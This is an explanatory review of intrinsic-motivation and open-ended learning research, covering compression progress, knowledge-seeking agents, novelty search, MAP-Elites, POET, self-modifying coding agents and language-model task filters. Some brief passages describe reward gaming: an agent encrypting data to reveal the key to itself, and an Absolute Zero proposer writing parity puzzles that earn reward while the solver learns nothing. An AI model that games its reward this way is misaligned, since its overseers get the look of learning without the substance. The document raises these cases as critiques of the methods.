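The agent's reward is the number of bits saved when its compressor improves, and a discovery is an unusually large saving. Schmidhuber's favourite example is gravity. A short formula lets a person describe many falling apples without recording every position of each one. Newton's law shortened that description, and Einstein's theory shortened it again by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

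The agent has to test the old and new compressors on the same history, so that it isn't rewarded merely for moving from noise to something predictable. This also discourages forgetting, since a compressor that forgot something useful would make the compressed history longer again. But a program tested on old data could memorise yesterday's coin tosses and then "predict" every one of them. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) therefore includes the size of the compressor in C. Memorising 1,000 tosses removes 1,000 bits of corrections but adds about 1,000 bits to the program, so C stays about the same.

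The measure can also account for speed. One version in *Driven by Compression Progress* adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. An agent can then earn reward by finding a faster way to calculate something it could already calculate.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that information gain, learning progress and compression progress overlap a lot, but none includes the others. Learning progress works with any measure of error. Neither it nor information gain usually accounts for the size of the model, but compression progress does, so it is sensitive to whether the agent has found a simple explanation or a long list of facts.

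If learning is measured by compression, an agent can also learn just by thinking. The decimal digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, which can do no better than guess the next one, but a short program generates all of them. An agent that had stored a million digits and then found that program would save millions of bits without observing anything new. Information gain, at least in its ideal form, doesn't count this as learning, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner has already worked out every consequence of its hypotheses and only new observations can change its beliefs. Information gain is therefore a poor description of curiosity in mathematics, where most of the work is finding out what follows from things people already know.

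Schmidhuber applies the idea widely. He defines beauty as simplicity for a particular observer and interestingness as the rate at which something is becoming simpler. A listener choosing a song should therefore avoid both the one he has just heard ten times and one so strange that he can find no pattern in it. Schmidhuber extends the account to paintings, jokes, and the grin he noticed in a mirror while learning to juggle. Much of the account fits these examples well, but he mostly offers it as an interpretation of familiar experiences. He suggests experiments that could test it, such as asking people whether they enjoy something most when their predictions are improving fastest.

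### The ideal knowledge seeker

Theorists have also worked out how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave if its only objective were to gain knowledge. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives environment ν an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments therefore start out more probable. AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

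Laurent Orseau kept the hypotheses but replaced the reward with knowledge. His entropy-seeking agent earns −log₂ ξ(e) for an observation e, where ξ(e) is the probability that its weighted hypotheses together assigned to e. His information-seeking agent earns the information gain. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that seeking improbable observations amounts to seeking knowledge if the environment is deterministic. In such an environment, whatever the agent observes had a true probability of 1, so only the agent's ignorance can make it seem improbable.

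The two agents respond differently to noise. In room 2 the entropy-seeking agent earns 20 bits from every look, forever, while the information-seeking agent earns nothing. Aslanides tested small, computable versions of both in a 10-by-10 grid. When a source of noise was available, the entropy-seeking agents stayed with it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. His agents chose among far fewer hypotheses than Orseau's ideal ones, but they behaved as the theory predicts.

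*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises proofs by Orseau and colleagues that, in any deterministic computable environment, both agents eventually do as well by their own standard as any policy could. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. AIXI generally doesn't learn this. It learns what its own behaviour is worth, but it can decide too early that exploring further would waste reward. Aslanides states that the information-seeking agent also approaches the best possible performance in noisy environments.

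These guarantees are strong, but they have no time limit. Some hypotheses also can't be tested in advance. For example, no observation before next Tuesday could rule out the hypothesis that emeralds are green and will turn blue after that day. Exploration can also be fatal. Aslanides notes that if an unknown environment contains traps, an agent can be sure of approaching the best possible performance only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. The agent then counts as optimal under the definition, because no policy can do better once it is trapped.

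Knowledge seeking can also help an agent that has a different objective. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally maximises reward, but at every step it calculates how much it could learn by exploring. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for a while. Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp's average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including noisy ones. AIXI has no such guarantee. BayesExp's guarantee is probably the best theoretical reason to give an agent some drive to learn in addition to its task, although it concerns performance in the very long run.

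No computer can calculate the weights 2^(−K(ν)), because no program can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. Leike and Hutter prove that policies arbitrarily close to the best one are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. They prove only a weaker bound for the exact best policies.

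Even ideal definitions can go wrong in small ways. Some of the hypotheses describe environments that may stop, so their probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible environments and two actions. One action can reveal which environment the agent is in but usually produces no observation. The other produces the same observation half the time and nothing otherwise. If the probabilities aren't rescaled to add up to 1, the entropy-seeking agent scores the informative action at 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it picks the useless one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a broad class of goals that includes Orseau's entropy seekers. They argue that the missing probability could represent ignorance just as naturally as a chance of death, and the choice affects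 what the agent's goal means.

### Scores for the four rooms

In the four-room example, suppose the agent looks 50 times in a single room, which is one full pass through the pages if it is in room 3 or 4. For compression, suppose it stores every screen as 20 raw dots before searching for a shorter description. The table ignores the few bits needed to specify which kind of description the agent is using.

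| Room | Information gain | Fall in expected squared error per look | Bits saved by compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one picture | 20 bits | 5 | 980 |
| 2, coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 50 random pages | 1,000 bits | 5 | about 0 |
| 4, 50 pages from a rule | 4 bits | at most 5 | about 996 |

All three measures give room 2 a zero, as intended, but only if the agent knows that the coins are fair.

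An agent rewarded for information gain goes to room 3 and memorises a thousand random dots. It prefers room 3 from the start because its first look there gains 20 bits, compared with 4 bits in room 4. This is correct by the measure's own standard, since the agent has learned a thousand things it did not know and every bit of knowledge has the same value. A designer could avoid this result by counting only beliefs about general rules, but would then have to specify which beliefs those are. That is much the same problem as deciding which differences count as new.

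An agent that considers only total learning progress would have almost no preference among rooms 1, 3 and 4. But progress is faster in rooms 1 and 4, where one look removes all the error, than in room 3, where one look removes only a fiftieth of it. An agent that always pursued the fastest progress would finish rooms 1 and 4 almost at once and spend the rest of its time in room 3.

Compression progress is the only one of the three that ranks room 4 first. Random dots have no description much shorter than a list of the dots, so room 3 scores nothing on the first pass. It would score on a second pass, because the agent could save space by noting that the pages repeat. Room 1 comes a close second, though, because the agent makes the trivial discovery that the picture never changes.

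The high score in room 4 also depends on the agent having stored the screens inefficiently. If it recognised the rule from the first page, it would store 4 bits instead of 20 and never need to store another page, so it would save 16 bits in total, while the slower agent saves 996. Prediction error also gave slow learners higher scores. An agent that can influence its own data may be able to exploit this. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that it could encrypt something simple and then reveal the key to itself.

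### Knowing in advance

A more practical objection is that an agent usually finds out how much it can learn from something only after learning it. A scientist choosing between two research topics can't spend five years on each and then pick the one that taught her more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this a serious drawback of all three measures for any system that has to decide where to spend its effort. Training on everything to see what works would take far too much computation.

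The usual answer is for the agent to learn to predict progress. In Schmidhuber's example, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. Because the colour reliably indicates the contents, an agent that has opened a few boxes can learn to open the next red one, anticipating progress before it has seen inside.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why predicting progress is hard. What is interesting changes as the agent learns, so old examples soon become misleading. The agent may have to complete a whole round of training to find out how much it learned from a single example. And when a model improves after training on thousands of items, it is very difficult to tell which items were responsible. Planning ahead is also hard, because the computation needed to find the best exploratory plan grows exponentially with the number of steps.

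Their own proposal is to define interestingness as expected future compression progress, and to ask how much of it an agent could predict from past progress alone. They combine the agent's compressed history with the new object into a single string of bits. The object might be random and add only noise, it might contain a pattern of its own, or it might share structure with the history, so that each makes the other easier to describe. They find the third case the most interesting.

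To follow the argument, imagine searching through possible models of the data in order of complexity. Most models merely shift bits around, because each bit added to the model saves one bit elsewhere. A breakthrough is a model that makes the total description shorter. Let m be the complexity of the model that gave the last breakthrough, and t the complexity that the search has reached. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two of the three priors they consider, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly

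P ≈ 2^−(t − m)

If the last breakthrough came at 20 bits and the search has reached 30 bits, the chance of another breakthrough is about one in a thousand, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit without a breakthrough halves that chance. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter by comparison, although many practical systems choose what to study by the size of the latest improvement.

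The gap t − m measures effort, which the proof converts into running time using the busy beaver function. This function gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it halts. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

The prior describes what kind of data the agent expects the world to produce, and it greatly affects how much future progress the agent should expect. The length prior treats the data as if a monkey had typed it directly, and the algorithmic prior treats it as if a monkey had typed a program that produces it. Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the search has reached models of 200 bits. If another breakthrough exists, the agent should expect it to save about 2 bits under the length prior and about 400 under the algorithmic prior. A breakthrough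 is also about 800 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected future progress is about 160,000 times as large (200 × 800). Under a third prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because it would already have found any fast explanation.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber then checked whether the pattern holds with realistic running times. They ran every program up to a certain size for at most 100,000 steps on each of three very simple systems, and recorded when they found shorter programs that produced the same output.

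| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Rules repeatedly rewrite a string of letters | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | A row of 512 cells updates according to each cell's neighbours | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language, used here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

In all three, the average remaining progress fell as the time since the last improvement grew, and it was higher under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. The prior that penalises running time gave more remaining progress than the theory predicted, particularly for Rule 110, where hardly any programs finish quickly.

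The tests are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on impossible running times. They are weaker evidence about real research, because the data came from tiny programs and the averages were weighted by the same priors that the theory assumes. Mathematicians went about 350 years without a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an agent that followed the rule strictly would have stopped working on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that breakthroughs can follow long periods without discoveries, but under their assumptions this is rare. They also suspect that weather, living organisms and similar subjects have patterns at many levels, so a long record of discoveries there would be reason to expect more than the theory allows. I think this is the result's main weakness as practical advice, because the subjects people most want a curious machine to study probably have such patterns.

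### Problems of the right difficulty

An agent could predict from a problem's difficulty how much it would learn. A learner gains little from problems that it always or never solves, so the agent could look for problems that it solves only some of the time. It can estimate difficulty from a few attempts, without completing any training first.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a language-model training method on this idea, called Absolute Zero. A single model plays two parts. As the proposer, it writes short computer programs and turns them into puzzles. As the solver, it has to work out a program's output from its input, an input that would give a certain output, or the program itself from examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so people don't need to supply any problems or solutions. If p is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is

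r = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0

With eight attempts, a puzzle earns the proposer nothing if the solver gets it right every time or never, 0.5 if the solver gets it right four times, and 0.875 if only once. The proposer therefore earns the most from puzzles that are almost impossible for the solver. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which is when the outcome of an attempt is hardest to predict. It has no computer to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and "success" means agreeing with that answer.

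Zhao and colleagues report that the training improved their models at both coding and mathematics. This shows that a model can usefully set problems for itself when something reliable checks the answers. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code, so the result doesn't show that a model could start from nothing.

Intermediate difficulty is also only a proxy for learning. If a puzzle required the solver to predict a coin toss, its success rate would stay at about one half, and the proposer would earn 0.5 each time. Absolute Zero guards against this by running each program more than once and rejecting it if the output changes. But the proposer could write a program that puts its input through many rounds of complicated arithmetic and reports only whether the result is odd or even. This program would pass the check because its output never changes. A solver that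 couldn't follow the arithmetic would still guess right half the time, so the proposer could keep earning 0.5 for such puzzles while the solver learned nothing.

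## The view that discovery needs no fixed objective

An agent that seeks to learn still has one quantity to increase. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who work on programs that imitate evolution, argue that scoring progress towards an ambitious goal can do more harm than good, because the discoveries that eventually lead to the goal, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises this argument from Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

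For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephone lines, and decades later the tubes made the first electronic computers possible. A committee in 1910 that funded inventions by how closely they resembled a computer would probably have spent its money on mechanical calculators.

### How a score can mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to find the solution in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get out.

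Their main example is a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest walls and four that show the direction of the goal. The obvious score is

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when its time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

Suppose one dead end stops 3 metres from the goal, while the only open route first takes the robot to a point 20 metres from it. A robot stuck in the dead end scores b − 3 and one that has started along the right route scores b − 20, so a search that keeps the highest scorers discards the second robot. A designer could fix this by rewarding each stage of the right route, but would need to know the route already.

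### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, which Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first described, replaces the score with a measure of how different each candidate's behaviour is from what came before:

1. The program creates a population of candidates and lets each one act.
2. It describes each candidate's behaviour with a list of numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot finished.
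3. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and calculates the average distance to the k most similar ones.
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if this average is above a threshold.
5. It copies the most novel candidates with random changes, and repeats the process with the copies.

The formula for novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

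where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of candidate x. For example, suppose k is 2 and earlier robots finished 2, 4 and 6 metres along a corridor. A robot that finishes at 5 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours and scores 1. A robot that finishes at 12 metres scores 7, the average of 6 and 8. (In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances.)

The program still maximises a number, but the behaviour that gets a high number keeps changing. Once several robots have finished near 12 metres, another robot that finishes there scores very low. The program uses the goal only to stop the search once a robot reaches it, not to choose which robots to copy.

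The program compares the outcomes of whole attempts, whereas the novelty bonuses discussed earlier reward an agent for each unfamiliar state it visits. The archive also keeps a lasting record of where the search has been, which makes the search less likely to keep returning to the same places.

Lehman and Stanley respond to the worry that there are endless ways to be different. They argue that many networks produce the same behaviour, and that walls and physics limit how a robot can behave. They also used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so the search tends to try simple behaviours before complicated ones.

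### What happened in the mazes

Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three ways of choosing which robots to copy: by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and at random.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty | Runs solved by closeness to the goal | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

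In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while the search that followed the score needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, following the score was no better than choosing at random. Since the rest of the program was identical, these results are strong evidence that the score caused the failure.

Novelty search also worked on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. Rewarding distance can favour a robot that throws itself forward and falls. Under novelty search, falling in a new way scores highly at first, but the number of ways to fall is limited, so a robot eventually has to stay up to do something new. In 50 runs of each method, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, while those selected for distance covered 2.88 metres on average and 6.8 metres at best.

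With two outer walls removed, however, novelty search's advantage in the hard maze almost disappeared. A robot could wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. This shows that novelty search relied on the walls to make new behaviour hard to produce. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better without those walls, so the result doesn't support returning to that objective.

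### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution that it has already found. A robot that walks well scores no higher than one that walks badly in an equally unusual way. Quality-diversity algorithms address this by searching for many different solutions and trying to make each one good of its kind.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known example. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program divides each feature's range into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. Ten intervals each for height and weight give 100 cells.

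The program begins with some random designs and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy goes in; otherwise, the faster of the two robots stays. A slow, heavy robot can survive because it never competes with light ones.

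In MAP-Elites, a changed copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so the best light robot may descend from a heavy one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. This supports the idea of stepping stones more directly than the maze does, because each separate search was aimed at a specific cell and still did worse.

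MAP-Elites also produces a map that can be useful in itself. A drug company could use it to see how the effectiveness of the best molecule changes with its size and cost. But filling the map takes many trials, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. They suggest that good solutions in different cells often share underlying features, which a search could use to reduce the number of trials.

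### Problems that evolve with their solvers

In both methods the problem stays the same, so new behaviour may run out. Living things also create problems for one another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) gives the example of trees, whose leaves are food that giraffes and caterpillars reach in different ways.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a program that creates problems while learning to solve them. Each problem is an obstacle course with its own simulated two-legged walker. The program makes changed copies of existing courses, trains each walker on its own course, and periodically tries walkers from one course on another. A walker may therefore learn something on one course that another course requires. Hughes and colleagues report that POET eventually solved courses that direct training could not.

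POET can create new problems only within limits its designers set. It can change the obstacles and their difficulty, but it can't turn an obstacle course into a swimming race or a chess game. Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once the walkers can solve every course the program can describe. *Enhanced POET* also acknowledges that the original program had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

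### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers in this field often say they want open-endedness, but for a long time they had no agreed, precise definition of it. Hughes and colleagues proposed one based on how well an observer can predict what a system produces next. An artefact is anything the system produces, such as a design, a scientific paper or a new version of a game-playing program. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after studying the first t artefacts, and let E denote the average over any randomness. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

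**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition is that, for an observer who stops studying the artefacts, every artefact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The second is that an observer who keeps studying gets better at predicting each future artefact as they study more of the earlier ones.

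The simple case ℓ(t, T) = T − t meets both conditions. Somebody who stops after artefact 10 has an error of 10 on artefact 20 and 20 on artefact 30. If they continue to artefact 15, their error on artefact 20 falls to 5.

Pure noise fails the test. A noisy television is learnable at first, because an observer can learn how the noise is distributed. But no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one, and once the observer knows the distribution there is nothing more to learn. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to new, unrelated kinds of noise. It can keep producing surprises, but it isn't learnable, because studying the earlier kinds of noise doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

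All four rooms in the toy building fail too. If the observer measures error in bits, its error is always 20 bits for every picture in room 2. In room 3, its error is 20 bits for each unseen page, and the pages already seen don't help. Rooms 1 and 4 hold no more surprises after the first look. To have a chance of passing, a room would need to keep introducing harder rules that build on its earlier ones. Even that room could fail, because the strict definition requires the observer's error to fall with every look. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a version that allows occasional increases.

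The definition includes an observer because the same system can be open-ended for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but would never understand any of them. A superintelligent alien might find nothing new in the designs because it understands them all. A student of aerospace engineering could be surprised by the designs and learn from them.

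The observer also decides what counts as an error, and therefore what is interesting. A student reading research papers would probably ignore the font and try to predict the methods. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to settle what counts as an error without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's output, invent something more interesting, and give the system credit for it.

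They include a time horizon because a system may be open-ended for a month and then stop. Their example is AdA, an agent that trained on a changing selection from 25 billion task variants in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month. The observer's memory also matters, because someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order could keep learning for years but would eventually forget the earlier articles that made the later ones understandable.

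This is useful as a test but harder to use as an objective. Nobody can check an endless sequence, and the program would need a model of its observer to choose which artefacts to make. A system can also pass the test without having searched thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, but other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind, and that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

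### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to agents that write software. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real agents, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

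The archive began with one agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files. The language model never changed, but the agents could rewrite the code around it. In each round, the program picked an agent from the archive, and another language model studied a task the agent had failed and proposed an improvement. The agent then tried to make that improvement to its own code. The new version entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it performed worse than its parent. In the main experiment, about half of the new versions passed this test.

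The chance of picking an agent was proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of its direct descendants that could still edit code. An agent that solved half the tasks and had no descendants had a weight of 0.5. With nine descendants, its weight fell to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solved only 20% of the tasks and had none. Weak agents therefore had some chance of producing descendants, especially if nobody had built on them yet.

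After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, and tested three simpler versions of the method.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
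| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly helped, since always modifying the latest agent made almost no progress. Comparing it with always modifying the best agent is a better test of stepping stones, and that difference was only four tasks on Polyglot. But three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with little variation, so the difference probably isn't just luck. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also did worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

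On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% for the first agent. The gain is still large, but the 38% score on 50 tasks overstated the agent's performance, perhaps because the search had used those tasks to select agents. The changes included more precise editing tools and making several attempts before choosing one. They sometimes helped other language models a great deal. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the changes found on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

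Even so, the system selected agents mainly by a fixed benchmark score. Counting descendants spread the search over more agents but didn't measure whether an agent's behaviour was new, and the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system is tied to a single objective, and suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead selects agents using a measure based on an agent's clade, which consists of the agent and its descendants. This comes closer to measuring whether an agent is a good stepping stone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

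### The choices that remain

Critics can reasonably object that these methods move the objective into the choice of what to measure. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, and the goal of the maze is also a position. If they had counted left turns instead, the search could have filled its archive with robots spinning on the spot. MAP-Elites needs a person to choose both the features and the measure of performance. In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the same choice is made in deciding how the observer measures error.

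An experiment by Lehman and Stanley shows how much the description of a robot's behavior matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search could not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one at the same distance on the right route. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when it used the robot's final position.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a related objection to systems in which agents compete or evolve together. They argue that spreading the decision across many agents doesn't remove the need to judge what is worth pursuing.

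Lehman and Stanley agree that the measure of novelty must suit the problem. Their best reply is that choosing it takes much less knowledge than choosing the right direction. A person can see that the robot's final position matters without knowing the route, and final position would still be a suitable measure if the goal were elsewhere in the maze. The measure can also be crude. Novelty search still solved the hard maze reliably when they divided it into a grid and treated all positions in the same square as identical, even with only four squares. It also worked when they described each attempt by 200 recorded positions, or 400 numbers.

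Lehman and Stanley make a similar point about minimal criteria, which are conditions that a candidate must meet to remain in the search. In nature an organism has to reproduce, but it can do so as a tree or a giraffe. A minimal criterion can therefore rule out useless candidates without steering the rest towards a known answer. Lehman and Stanley point to mechanisms in nature that favour novelty, such as a preference for mates with rare traits, but they don't claim that evolution is explicitly a search for novelty. They also don't claim that novelty search is generally better than following an objective, only that a search can use many other kinds of information.

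This reply works well for the enclosed maze, where reaching almost any new final position requires some skill at getting past walls. It is less convincing for science or engineering, where there are endless ways to do something new and most are worthless, like final positions in the empty space outside the unenclosed maze. Lehman and Stanley recognise that the problem arises even in the enclosed maze. After a robot reaches the goal, the search could go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different places, and a person watching would soon lose interest. Lehman, Stanley and Clune later worked with Jenny Zhang on OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which new tasks people would find interesting.

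## The view that people must say what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of pointless novelty in which an agent could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is unfamiliar at first, and the agent does get better at producing it, so neither a novelty bonus nor a reward for learning gives it a reason to stop.

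Most people would tell an agent to stop exploring something uninteresting, though they might struggle to say what rule they were applying. Zhang and colleagues compare this to Justice Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". They argue that hand-written formulas for interestingness keep failing because agents find trivial ways to satisfy them. People make these judgements all the time and have left a huge written record of them. On this view, a designer should take the standard for what is worth exploring from people instead of trying to define it.

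### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat wrote his own standard of what is interesting into the rules of thumb behind AM, his program for developing new mathematical concepts. The program kept an agenda of possible next tasks, such as defining a new concept or exploring an existing one, each with reasons for thinking it worthwhile (Lenat, 1976).

Some rules rated concepts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes how a rating could depend on how many examples a concept had, or on its links to concepts that AM already rated highly. Other rules suggested where to look, such as at the inputs that give an operation's extreme outputs. When AM applied this rule to listing a number's divisors, it picked out the numbers with very few divisors, and so arrived at the primes.

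AM began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured, but could not prove, unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way.

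Other researchers wondered how much of this Lenat had put in himself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". If readers can't tell which rules produced a discovery, they can't tell whether those rules were general or their author had shaped them to reach something he already knew. Lenat conceded that parts of his account had been sloppy.

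In 1984 Douglas Lenat and John Seely Brown suggested that AM had benefited from Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. Short Lisp programs correspond so closely to elementary mathematics that a small change to one often produces another meaningful concept. For example, deleting one condition from a program that checks whether two lists are identical can leave a program that checks only whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

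Lenat, in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, called the rules AM's "source of power", so by his own account much of the judgement was his. AM is good evidence that one person's taste, written down in enough detail, can guide a program through an enormous space of concepts. But Lenat already knew that numbers and primes were valuable, so AM's rediscovery of them is weak evidence that the same rules would identify something valuable that he had never seen. His next program, EURISKO, could revise its own rules.

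More recently, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules. As Gangloff describes it, the model writes and revises small programs that rate concepts, and the system keeps the programs that lead it to discover more concepts. Replacing the human author in this way also removes the human standard, because the system counts concepts whether or not anyone wants them.

### Asking a language model

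Zhang and colleagues get the standard from a large language model. Such a model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people mention what interests or bores them, so it may be able to predict their verdict on a task that nobody has written about. OMNI combines this verdict with learning progress:

1. The program regularly tests the agent on the available tasks and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each, one slower to change than the other. The gap between them measures learning progress. Falls count as well as rises, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
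2. The language model receives a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, the tasks to judge, and some examples of such judgements. It labels each task as interesting or boring.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It picks training tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game *Minecraft*. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that only added a number to one of these, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were progressing equally fast on all 105 tasks it can learn, learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the training. The filter would give them over 99% if it labeled every task correctly.

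They also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Chosen at random | Chosen by learning progress | Learning progress and a language model |
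|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the filtered agent learned more tasks overall, even though the count includes the boring ones it had mostly skipped. This is probably because the skills overlap. For example, an agent that can make a stone pickaxe has had plenty of practice at collecting wood.

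The Crafter result is strong evidence that ignoring dull variations helps an agent learn. It is weaker evidence that language models share human taste, because the researchers decided which tasks were dull and chose easy cases. The agent did hardly any better when they replaced the language model with an "oracle" that gave ideal judgments, so the model had evidently drawn the distinction they intended. The model also handled dull tasks made by combining two interesting tasks or rewording one. But few people would dispute that "collect 7 wood" adds little to "collect 6 wood", whereas scientists constantly disagree about which research is worth doing.

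The kitchen result is harder to interpret. There the language model generated the tasks, while the comparison agents got random ones that were mostly too difficult. Much of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 may therefore come from the model proposing kitchen tasks that a beginner can manage.

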